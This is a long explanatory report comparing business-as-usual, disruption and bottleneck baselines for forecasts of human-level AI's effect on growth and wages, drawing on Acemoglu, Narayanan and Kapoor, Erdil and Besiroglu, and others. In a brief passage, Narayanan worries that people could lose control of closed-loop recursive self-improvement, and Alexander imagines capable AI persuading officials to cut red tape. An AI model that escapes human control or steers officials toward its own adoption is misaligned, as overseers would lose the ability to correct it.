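# Which scenarios should serve as baselines for forecasts of human-level AI's impact

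## What a baseline is and why forecasts of human-level AI need one

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well. Economists, AI researchers and government agencies have tried to estimate how such systems, or weaker ones developed on the way to them, would affect growth, wages and jobs. Every such estimate starts from a baseline, the path or hypothesis that a forecaster assumes unless there is reason to reject it. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

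In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) lists fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points a year, from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Others include 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.25 to 0.6 for the United States from the OECD, 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs, and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The next highest after that is 18, from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the highest is 30, from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI.

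The two highest estimates are total growth rates, so comparing them with the rest requires subtracting two or three points of ordinary growth from each. GATE reaches 30 percent by 2035 under its default settings, but Cunningham notes that its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth that fast in the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a scenario in which machines take over all work within 20 years. The estimates also cover different places. To put them on one chart, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) had to apply growth rates for the whole world, or for 47 countries, to American output. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap between the estimates.

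The estimates also measure different quantities. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a country's economic output, and real GDP excludes changes in prices. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour and capital, and in the United States it recently ran at about 1 percent a year. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year is for TFP growth, and it adds up to at most 0.71 percent over a decade. Potlogea and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, put his figure for GDP at under 2 percent over ten years, which is larger because a more productive economy also draws in more capital. A third quantity, the labour share, is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States by the usual convention. If the labour share falls far enough, wages can drop even while output grows rapidly.

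Commentators often sort the forecasters into AI insiders and economists. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite Cunningham's list as evidence that double-digit predictions are common among insiders, and they add other examples. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent and more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as 100 percent annual growth.

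Researchers disagree about why the two groups differ. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers expect human-level AI while most economists do not, and that the low estimates cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. If so, many of the low figures are not forecasts of human-level AI. A large survey discussed below suggests that the difference comes instead from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect an economy. The estimates also don't divide neatly by profession. Korinek, an economist, co-authored both the 2.8 and the 18 estimates, and the change between the two papers was the scenario he started from.

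### What the growth rates imply

Growth compounds, so seemingly small differences in the annual rate become large differences in income. Income that grows at a rate g for T years multiplies by (1 + g)^T, so the rate needed to multiply income by M is g = M^(1/T) − 1. Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters first decide how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then calculate the annual rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent.

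| Annual growth | Years to double | Multiple of today's income after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

The table assumes that growth jumps to its new rate at once. If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same income by year 15. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must average 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double, and 24.7 percent for income to rise tenfold.

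Explosive growth usually means growth about ten or more times faster than today's. That would be roughly 20 percent a year for the United States and roughly 30 percent for the world economy, which now grows at about 3 percent. Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent is lower, but it would still make the United States between four and eight times as rich in 15 years.

### Why definitions of human-level AI differ

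Most of the literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets out eight definitions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that can do most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Another uses psychologists' tests of reasoning and memory, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Researchers worried about safety focus on whether AI can pursue goals on its own or carry out the research that produces better AI. People pick the definition that suits what they want to know, so a test of autonomy is of little use to someone planning for unemployment.

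The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires both that capable machines exist and that firms use them. They describe the earlier milestone inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Expectations have changed since the survey. By April 2026, as O'Neill and colleagues report, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2032 for the first general AI system, though its test is easier to pass than many definitions of AGI.

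The term "transformative AI" causes particular trouble for economic forecasts because it often means AI that changes the economy by some stated amount. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that drives growth in world output to 20 or 30 percent a year. Forecasters who use this definition can estimate whether and when such AI will arrive, but not how much it would raise growth, because the definition already specifies that.

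Defining human-level AI by the cognitive work it can do avoids this. The definition leaves open how fast firms adopt the systems and how much output rises when they do. It excludes physical work, which would also need capable robots. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effect on society. AI researchers usually forecast the existence of a capability, while economists usually forecast its effect. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

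### Four meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" is just as loose, and it hides more, since forecasters rarely stop to define it.

Studies that try to isolate AI's contribution use a modelled economy without AI as their baseline. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios for the years to 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent larger in the substantial one and 32 percent larger in the extreme one. If the 32 percent built up evenly over four years, AI would add about 7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is within the gap in Cunningham's list. Because no one can observe the economy without AI, the comparison depends more and more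 on the modeller's judgement of what would have happened otherwise as the technology spreads.

A baseline can also be a central estimate, the outcome a forecaster thinks reality is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year by 2030. The economists' forecast already accounts for AI, since they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by then. Medians also leave out unlikely extremes, so two people who report the same median may be worried about quite different futures. If a forecaster gives an 86 percent chance to growth of 2 percent and a 14 percent chance to growth of 30 percent, the median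 is 2 percent but the probability-weighted average is 5.9 percent.

In arguments about whether to take explosive growth seriously, the baseline is the default hypothesis, and anyone who challenges it bears the burden of proof. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, her colleague Tom Davidson asked whether that was an "extraordinary claim" that a long record of growth near 3 percent should rule out, and concluded that it was not ruled out. Moll and Imas use the word "baseline" in much the same way, but to argue the other side. They call growth of 4 to 5 percent over the next 10 to 15 years a "much more reasonable baseline" than double digits, and list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth to happen. They say they are not making a forecast, so their baseline is not a central estimate, even though it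 includes a number.

Governments need a fixed baseline for planning so that they can measure decisions against it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, projects what the budget and the economy would look like if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. The agency acknowledges that laws change, but the assumption lets it estimate what a proposed law would cost.

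Official baselines put US growth near 2 percent a year. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Karger and colleagues give typical baselines, across government agencies and private forecasters, of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The medium-run figure is well supported, since eight of the nine forecasts they compare for 2025 to 2029 lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the other, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. The long-run figure has less support, since their comparison for 2045 to 2049 contains only two outside forecasts, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, both below 1.7.

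The official baseline already includes some effect from AI, though analysts easily mistake it for a no-AI path. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI, or about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. Adding a separate estimate of AI's effect to the baseline's 1.8 percent therefore counts those 0.1 points twice. The error is small now but will grow if CBO raises its allowance for AI. It could also mislead readers who compare forecasts, because the baseline already includes an AI effect close to Acemoglu's estimate, the most sceptical in Cunningham's list.

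The word "baseline" can even name opposite futures. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh call one of their scenarios "baseline AGI". Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that this scenario assumes full automation within 20 years, the outer end of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's range for AGI. Growth then rises to about 18 percent a year and wages collapse. "Baseline" here distinguishes the scenario from an "aggressive" one, in which full automation takes five years, and the same paper has a separate "business-as-usual" scenario. So a budget official might use "the baseline" to mean 2 percent growth with most people at work, while a growth theorist might use it to mean a future in which human labour is no longer a scarce input. Even careful authors use the word in more than one sense. Karger and colleagues apply it to official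 forecasts, to average growth over 2021 to 2025 and to their own respondents' unconditional predictions.

### Three starting positions

Forecasters who think about human-level AI tend to begin from one of three hypotheses, each of which serves its holders as a default.

The business-as-usual baseline is the assumption that AI's effects will resemble those of past general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through firms over decades. Growth stays roughly within its historical range, and people keep working, though often in different jobs.

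The disruption baseline is a scenario in which human-level AI breaks the historical pattern of growth and work. Its supporters point out that many copies of a trained system can run for the cost of hardware and power, and that such systems may eventually work out things that no person could.

In the bottleneck baseline, AI brings large gains, but output can rise only as fast as the tasks and inputs that AI does not improve allow.

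## The case for business as usual: AI as another general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, spreads through most of the economy, and people keep finding new uses for it. Two arguments support treating AI as one. Computer scientists who study how organisations use AI expect its effects to arrive over decades. Economists who add up the savings on individual tasks expect the effects to be small, at least over the next ten years. A forecaster can accept either claim without the other, and only the computer scientists mean theirs to cover human-level AI.

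Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They see AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions take it up, and they reject treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. The phrase is also partly a recommendation, because some of the slowness they predict comes from safety regulation that they want governments to keep. A government that scrapped those rules to win a race would undercut part of the forecast.

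### Why each stage has its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after firms, customs and laws have changed.

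In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan proposed measuring methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help professionals, early adoption with surveys, and the final stage, adaptation, with economic indicators. A jump in benchmark scores is therefore evidence of progress in methods but of little else. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is only part of what lawyers need.

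The main obstacle to turning a method into a useful product is often that mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because engineers could not let early versions crash freely. In offices, the obstacle is more often tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. AI systems may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share.

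Ajeya Cotra pressed Narayanan on this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate published in Asterisk. Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of the learning has to happen "within real organizations doing real tasks". Cotra asked what would happen if AI became better at transfer learning, or applying lessons from areas with plenty of data to areas with little. Such progress in the laboratory would weaken the limit Narayanan describes, because AI would need to learn less inside organizations.

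Adoption is even slower where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already caught. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

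### How electricity spread

The best-known precedent for a long delay is the electrification of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor take this example from the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, explain what held back the gains from electric power. Early in the twentieth century, factories were still laid out like water mills, with one power source turning a long central shaft and similar machines side by side along it. Owners who switched to electric power but kept the shaft gained little. From the 1910s, smaller motors let each machine run on its own, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and the assembly line followed. The new layout also required new ways of controlling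 production, which firms could find only by experiment. Workers gained autonomy, which changed whom firms hired and how they trained them.

Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years from the technology's invention. They also use the precedent to estimate the size of AI's effect. In Europe, output per hour worked grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932, a rise of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent when computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s. If AI resembles either wave, it will raise annual growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points for about a decade. The extra growth would fade once everyone had adopted the technology, as it did after both earlier waves.

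The timing is much less certain than the size, because the precedent gives good reason to expect a delay but doesn't show when the delay began. Aghion and Bunel start the thirty years in the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules, so they expect the gains within a few years. Starting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

Some economists apply the same history to human-level AI. Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, says the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity optimally. He thinks people at Anthropic who expect society to rebuild itself around AI in a year or two are badly wrong, because the rebuilding involves human beings, who change slowly.

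### Why faster progress in AI would barely change the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If inventing a method takes five years, and building products, changing habits and reorganising firms takes another thirty, then inventing it instantly would only shorten the wait from 35 years to 30. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they applied this argument to AGI, which they said would not shock the economy because diffusion takes decades.

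Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. The set of economically valuable tasks therefore keeps changing, so a system that could do every job of 2025 might not be able to do every job of 2045. They expect many of the new jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that the systems do it.

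Narayanan (2026) repeated the case after a year of rapid progress in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July. He reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task. A firm can safely hand work to the first agent but not the second, and Narayanan found that the benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish between them.

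Narayanan also said in the keynote that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", which recursive self-improvement could cause. But he argued that even if a company achieved recursive self-improvement within a year, people would not suddenly lose their jobs. A new cancer drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. Firms would still have to connect AI to their existing systems, and legislators would have to change laws that forbid some uses. He expects society to overcome these barriers over a couple of decades, with or without better models.

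In September 2026, Narayanan added that he would expect no discontinuity even if AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify in advance. He was concerned that people could lose control of "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors in a closed loop.

AI already speeds up AI research, though people remain involved. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Narayanan's condition has not yet been met, but a forecaster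 who relies on his framework now needs to keep checking whether it has been.

### A forecast or a default?

In a footnote to a September 2025 guide on their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile at first with their other statements, because if the obstacles all lie outside the laboratory, recursive self-improvement inside it should make little difference.

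*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor's view shares with its best-known rival, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor treat "strong AGI" as a property of a system and its environment together. They think that nobody can build it in a laboratory alone, because it has to learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if developers nevertheless build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. If it comes gradually, their framework may help along the way, but they consider the eventual outcome too distant to foresee.

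If human-level AI is instead defined only by what it can do, Narayanan and Kapoor do forecast that many years will pass between the first such system and its full effect on the economy. They make no forecast about an economy in which such systems already do most cognitive work. When they ask in their original essay what will come after the world it describes, they answer, "We do not know." They call that world the "median outcome", without giving probabilities, and the guide describes the framework as a "historically grounded default" against which to compare more exceptional accounts. The framework can therefore serve as a baseline for the transition, but using it to project wages in 2060 would go beyond anything they have argued.

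In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) raises an objection about this omitted endpoint. Once AI can do everything a person can do, and do it better, theahura writes, almost by definition no jobs will be left. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will move into supervising AI. But human-level AI could do much of the supervising too, so people would keep those jobs only if they chose to. Narayanan thinks they should, and says that keeping control will take policy and hard politics. Whether people continue to work would then depend partly on a political choice, which forecasters can't predict from the history of electricity.

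### The dispute over how fast people adopt AI

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answered the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, but that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that bought a prediction tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract and staff training, while a doctor can now type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He thinks AI spreads easily because it is so general and so like a human assistant that people can use it without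 redesigning their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that Alexander "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer him point by point. On adoption, they mainly argued that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

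Narayanan and Kapoor measure the right thing for a forecast of national output. Two surveys can find that most doctors use AI, yet the gains may still be small if most of that use is occasional. Alexander's evidence weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, because their list of 50 cautious uses consists of specialised prediction tools that an ordinary worker could never have picked up alone. But his evidence doesn't show that firms have reorganised around AI, and reorganisation was the slow part of electrification.

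Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on average use. He thinks the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the usual barriers because they are lightly regulated and unusually good at using their own products. If they use AI to build much more capable AI, he expects the new systems to help with the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape or by helping to retrofit factories. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot overcome external bottlenecks. This restates their position but doesn't quite answer Alexander's claim that a capable enough system would work on the bottlenecks themselves. Electricity is no guide on this point, because it could not help factory owners work out how to adopt it.

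In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander has since proposed measuring the disagreement by the "diffusion gap", the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and the moment when AI actually does half of them. He thinks the gap could be very short if AI becomes extremely good at organising its own adoption, or very long if regulation stands in the way and AI cannot get past it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, so the two sides disagree about something that could eventually be observed.

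### The economists' version: Hulten's theorem

Economists who expect small effects start from the cost of individual tasks. If accounting takes up 2 percent of an economy's spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the saving frees 0.2 percent of the economy's resources for other uses. Hulten's theorem shows that, for small changes in competitive markets, multiplying a task's share of GDP by the percentage fall in its cost gives approximately the whole gain in total factor productivity, so there is no need to trace the effects through every other industry.

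Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of the theorem to AI over ten years. His calculation has four inputs:

- Tasks that AI could speed up substantially account for 19.9 percent of GDP, according to a 2023 study of large language models by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- Using AI would pay in 23 percent of those tasks. This comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at current costs.
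- AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent where firms use it. This is the average of a 40 percent productivity gain in an experiment on professional writing and a 14 percent gain among customer-service staff.
- Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, and the calculation counts savings on labour only.

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 percent of the economy, and multiplying the last two gives an overall cost saving of 15.4 percent. The product of these two results is 0.71 percent over ten years, which is the source of the lowest figure in Cunningham's list. In a later version, which Acemoglu summarised for Fortune (2024), the cost saving is about 14 percent and the total is 0.66 percent.

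Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. He therefore lowers his estimate of the gain to less than 0.55 percent in the abstract of his 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reproduces.

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with other inputs and get a result almost ten times as large.

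| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks in which AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour share of the affected tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

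Aghion and Bunel's strongest correction is to the share of tasks in which using AI is profitable. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent implies that AI will be no cheaper to run in ten years than it is today. They instead assume that computing costs will keep falling by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the productivity gain over ten years would be 1.5 percent.

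The change to labour savings depends more on judgement. Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu left out because the task was narrowly defined. They also use a 25 percent gain for customer-service staff, reached after a few months with the tool, while Acemoglu uses the initial 14 percent.

The largest change, to the share of GDP exposed to AI, has the weakest support. The 60 percent figure comes from a study that measured exposure by the human abilities a job requires, and it is a share of US tasks, not of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares are similar.

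Using the lowest and highest plausible values for each input, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They note that the formula leaves out AI's effect on research, which could raise growth permanently, and the power of a few large technology companies to keep out competitors, which could lower it.

Most other studies using the same framework give estimates in the upper part of that range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) modelled 65 American industries separately and found a gain of up to 0.9 points a year in total factor productivity. An earlier study by Filippucci and colleagues, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, considered slow, medium and fast adoption. It found that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries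 such as the United States, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the highest estimate of this kind, 0.7 to 1.8 points, came from Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on records of how people use the company's model Claude. Even that would leave American growth below 4 percent a year.

### Applying the formula to human-level AI

These estimates describe systems well short of human level. Acemoglu's estimates of labour savings come from experiments with early chatbots and assistants, and he told Fortune readers that helping doctors with diagnosis would take much more reliable models. O'Neill and colleagues object that the low forecasts cover only AI of roughly GPT-4's ability, which is a fair criticism of his inputs. Putting larger numbers into the formula would not solve the problem, because the formula becomes inaccurate when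 the numbers are large.

Suppose AI could do the work behind 60 percent of GDP at a tenth of its present cost. Multiplying that 60 percent share by the 90 percent saving gives a productivity gain of 54 percent. But the economy could now make everything it made before with 46 percent of the resources. If people kept buying goods in the same proportions, and everyone whose work AI replaced found equally productive work elsewhere, output would rise by 117 percent. If people instead kept spending the same share of their income on each kind of good, buying far more of what had become cheap, output would roughly quadruple. The choice of method hardly matters with Acemoglu's small inputs, because all three methods give gains between 0.66 and 0.72 percent.

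How much this adds to annual growth depends on how long it takes. Over ten years, the gain of 117 percent amounts to about 8 percentage points a year, and a quadrupling to about 15. Over 40 years, which is how long electricity took, they amount to about 2 and 3.5 points a year. The small task shares that keep Acemoglu's estimate low would not apply to human-level AI, so a business-as-usual forecast has to assume slow diffusion. Even then, AI would add more to growth each year than electricity did.

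## The case for disruption from cheap copying of trained systems

A factory owner who installed electric motors in 1920 still had to hire people to work alongside them, and each of those people had taken about two decades to raise and train. Training an AI system is also expensive, but the developer pays for it only once and can then run as many copies as the available chips and electricity allow. If the system can do a person's job, a company that wants more workers can buy them much as it buys machines.

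Cheap copying matters because the supply of workers normally limits growth. A country can build machines much faster than it can add people, but extra machines are worth less when there is nobody to operate them, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. Copying would remove this problem, since investment could add workers as well as machines. The extra workers would raise output, and part of that output would pay for more copies. If some copies did research, their ideas would make the others more productive, and growth could keep getting faster.

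### Karnofsky's Duplicator

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, isolates the effect of copying by leaving AI out. He imagines a machine from the comic strip Calvin and Hobbes that instantly makes an adult copy of anyone who walks in. Each copy costs something, but the number of copies is unlimited. Copies of a chief executive could work at every level of the company, and copies of a leading biologist could follow up all the ideas she now has no time for.

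The larger effect comes from population. In Karnofsky's account, growth accelerated for most of history because new ideas led to more food, more food led to more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. New ideas then raised incomes but not population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because extra output could again support more people. Karnofsky acknowledges that researchers dispute how well this account fits the data on the last 5,000 years.

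In his numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year. Every 10 units are enough to make one more duplicate, and every 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 percent. Output would grow by 5 percent a year without duplication, but with it, growth is 15.5 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the ninth and 71 percent in the thirteenth. These figures assume that ideas never become harder to find, which is unrealistic, but they show why a growing population speeds up growth so much.

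### How cheap a copy has to be

A simple equation gives a first idea of how fast a real economy could grow this way. If capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, can do all the work, then:

growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose people save and invest 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year (depreciation). If the economy needs capital worth 3.5 years of output, it grows about 2 percent a year. If it needs capital worth only one year of output, it grows 20 percent a year.

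An economy in which robots do everything might grow no faster than the United States does today, if the robots and their factories are expensive enough. Cheap copies help, but mostly indirectly. American capital comes to roughly $420,000 per worker, so replacing each worker with a copy that costs $15,000 would add less than 4 percent to the capital stock and hardly change the ratio of capital to output. The ratio would fall to one year only if firms put many more copies to work with each machine or the economy shifted towards industries that need less capital.

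Erdil and Besiroglu's argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) relies on firms using more copies. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. In one of their models, technology stands still, firms can substitute workers for machines fairly easily, and people save 20 percent of output. Growth then exceeds 30 percent if a copy costs $15,000 or less. At that threshold, the whole capital stock, including copies, is worth only about eight months of output.

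Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of a copy's actual cost is also $15,000. They base it on the price of AI chips in 2023 and a best guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes robot bodies. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, a copy costs $150,000, and growth in the same model falls to about 6 percent. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that cost, but add that chip prices have been halving about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years.

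Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation treats depreciation as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that a chip lasts three years. They calculate that with depreciation of about 30 percent a year, people would have to save 40 percent of output. Some East Asian countries have done so, but Western countries have historically saved about half as much. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

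Other models also tie growth to the supply of computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AGI can end growth's dependence on human labour, with growth in computing resources driving progress instead. Rapid growth may not require full automation. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them.

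### Growth with today's factories

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, follows the other route, in which the economy shifts towards different industries. It uses US government data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. In its model, AI and robots replace every worker, but each industry otherwise keeps its present methods, so firms can't substitute AI copies for machines. The model finds the mix of industries that could reproduce itself fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

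| Added to the model at each step | Years to double, factories run as now | Years to double, factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and deliver capital | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of net output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of a copy matters much less here than in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If factories are run as they are now, making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time in the second row from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Most of the capital is in factories and equipment, so labour costs have to rise a long way before they dominate.

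The saving rate matters more. In every row but the last, people reinvest all output and consume nothing. In the last row, they still save about half of net output, which is what remains after replacing worn-out capital. If they saved only a fifth, as in the worked example above, the same model would give growth of roughly 10 percent a year, several times today's rate but well short of explosive growth. People might save more if returns are high, and countries competing for power might require it.

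The economy would also need time to expand the industries that make capital goods. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, these industries start out small, and expanding them is the main constraint. Energy production first doubles about four years after full automation, then doubles again in about two more years.

### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

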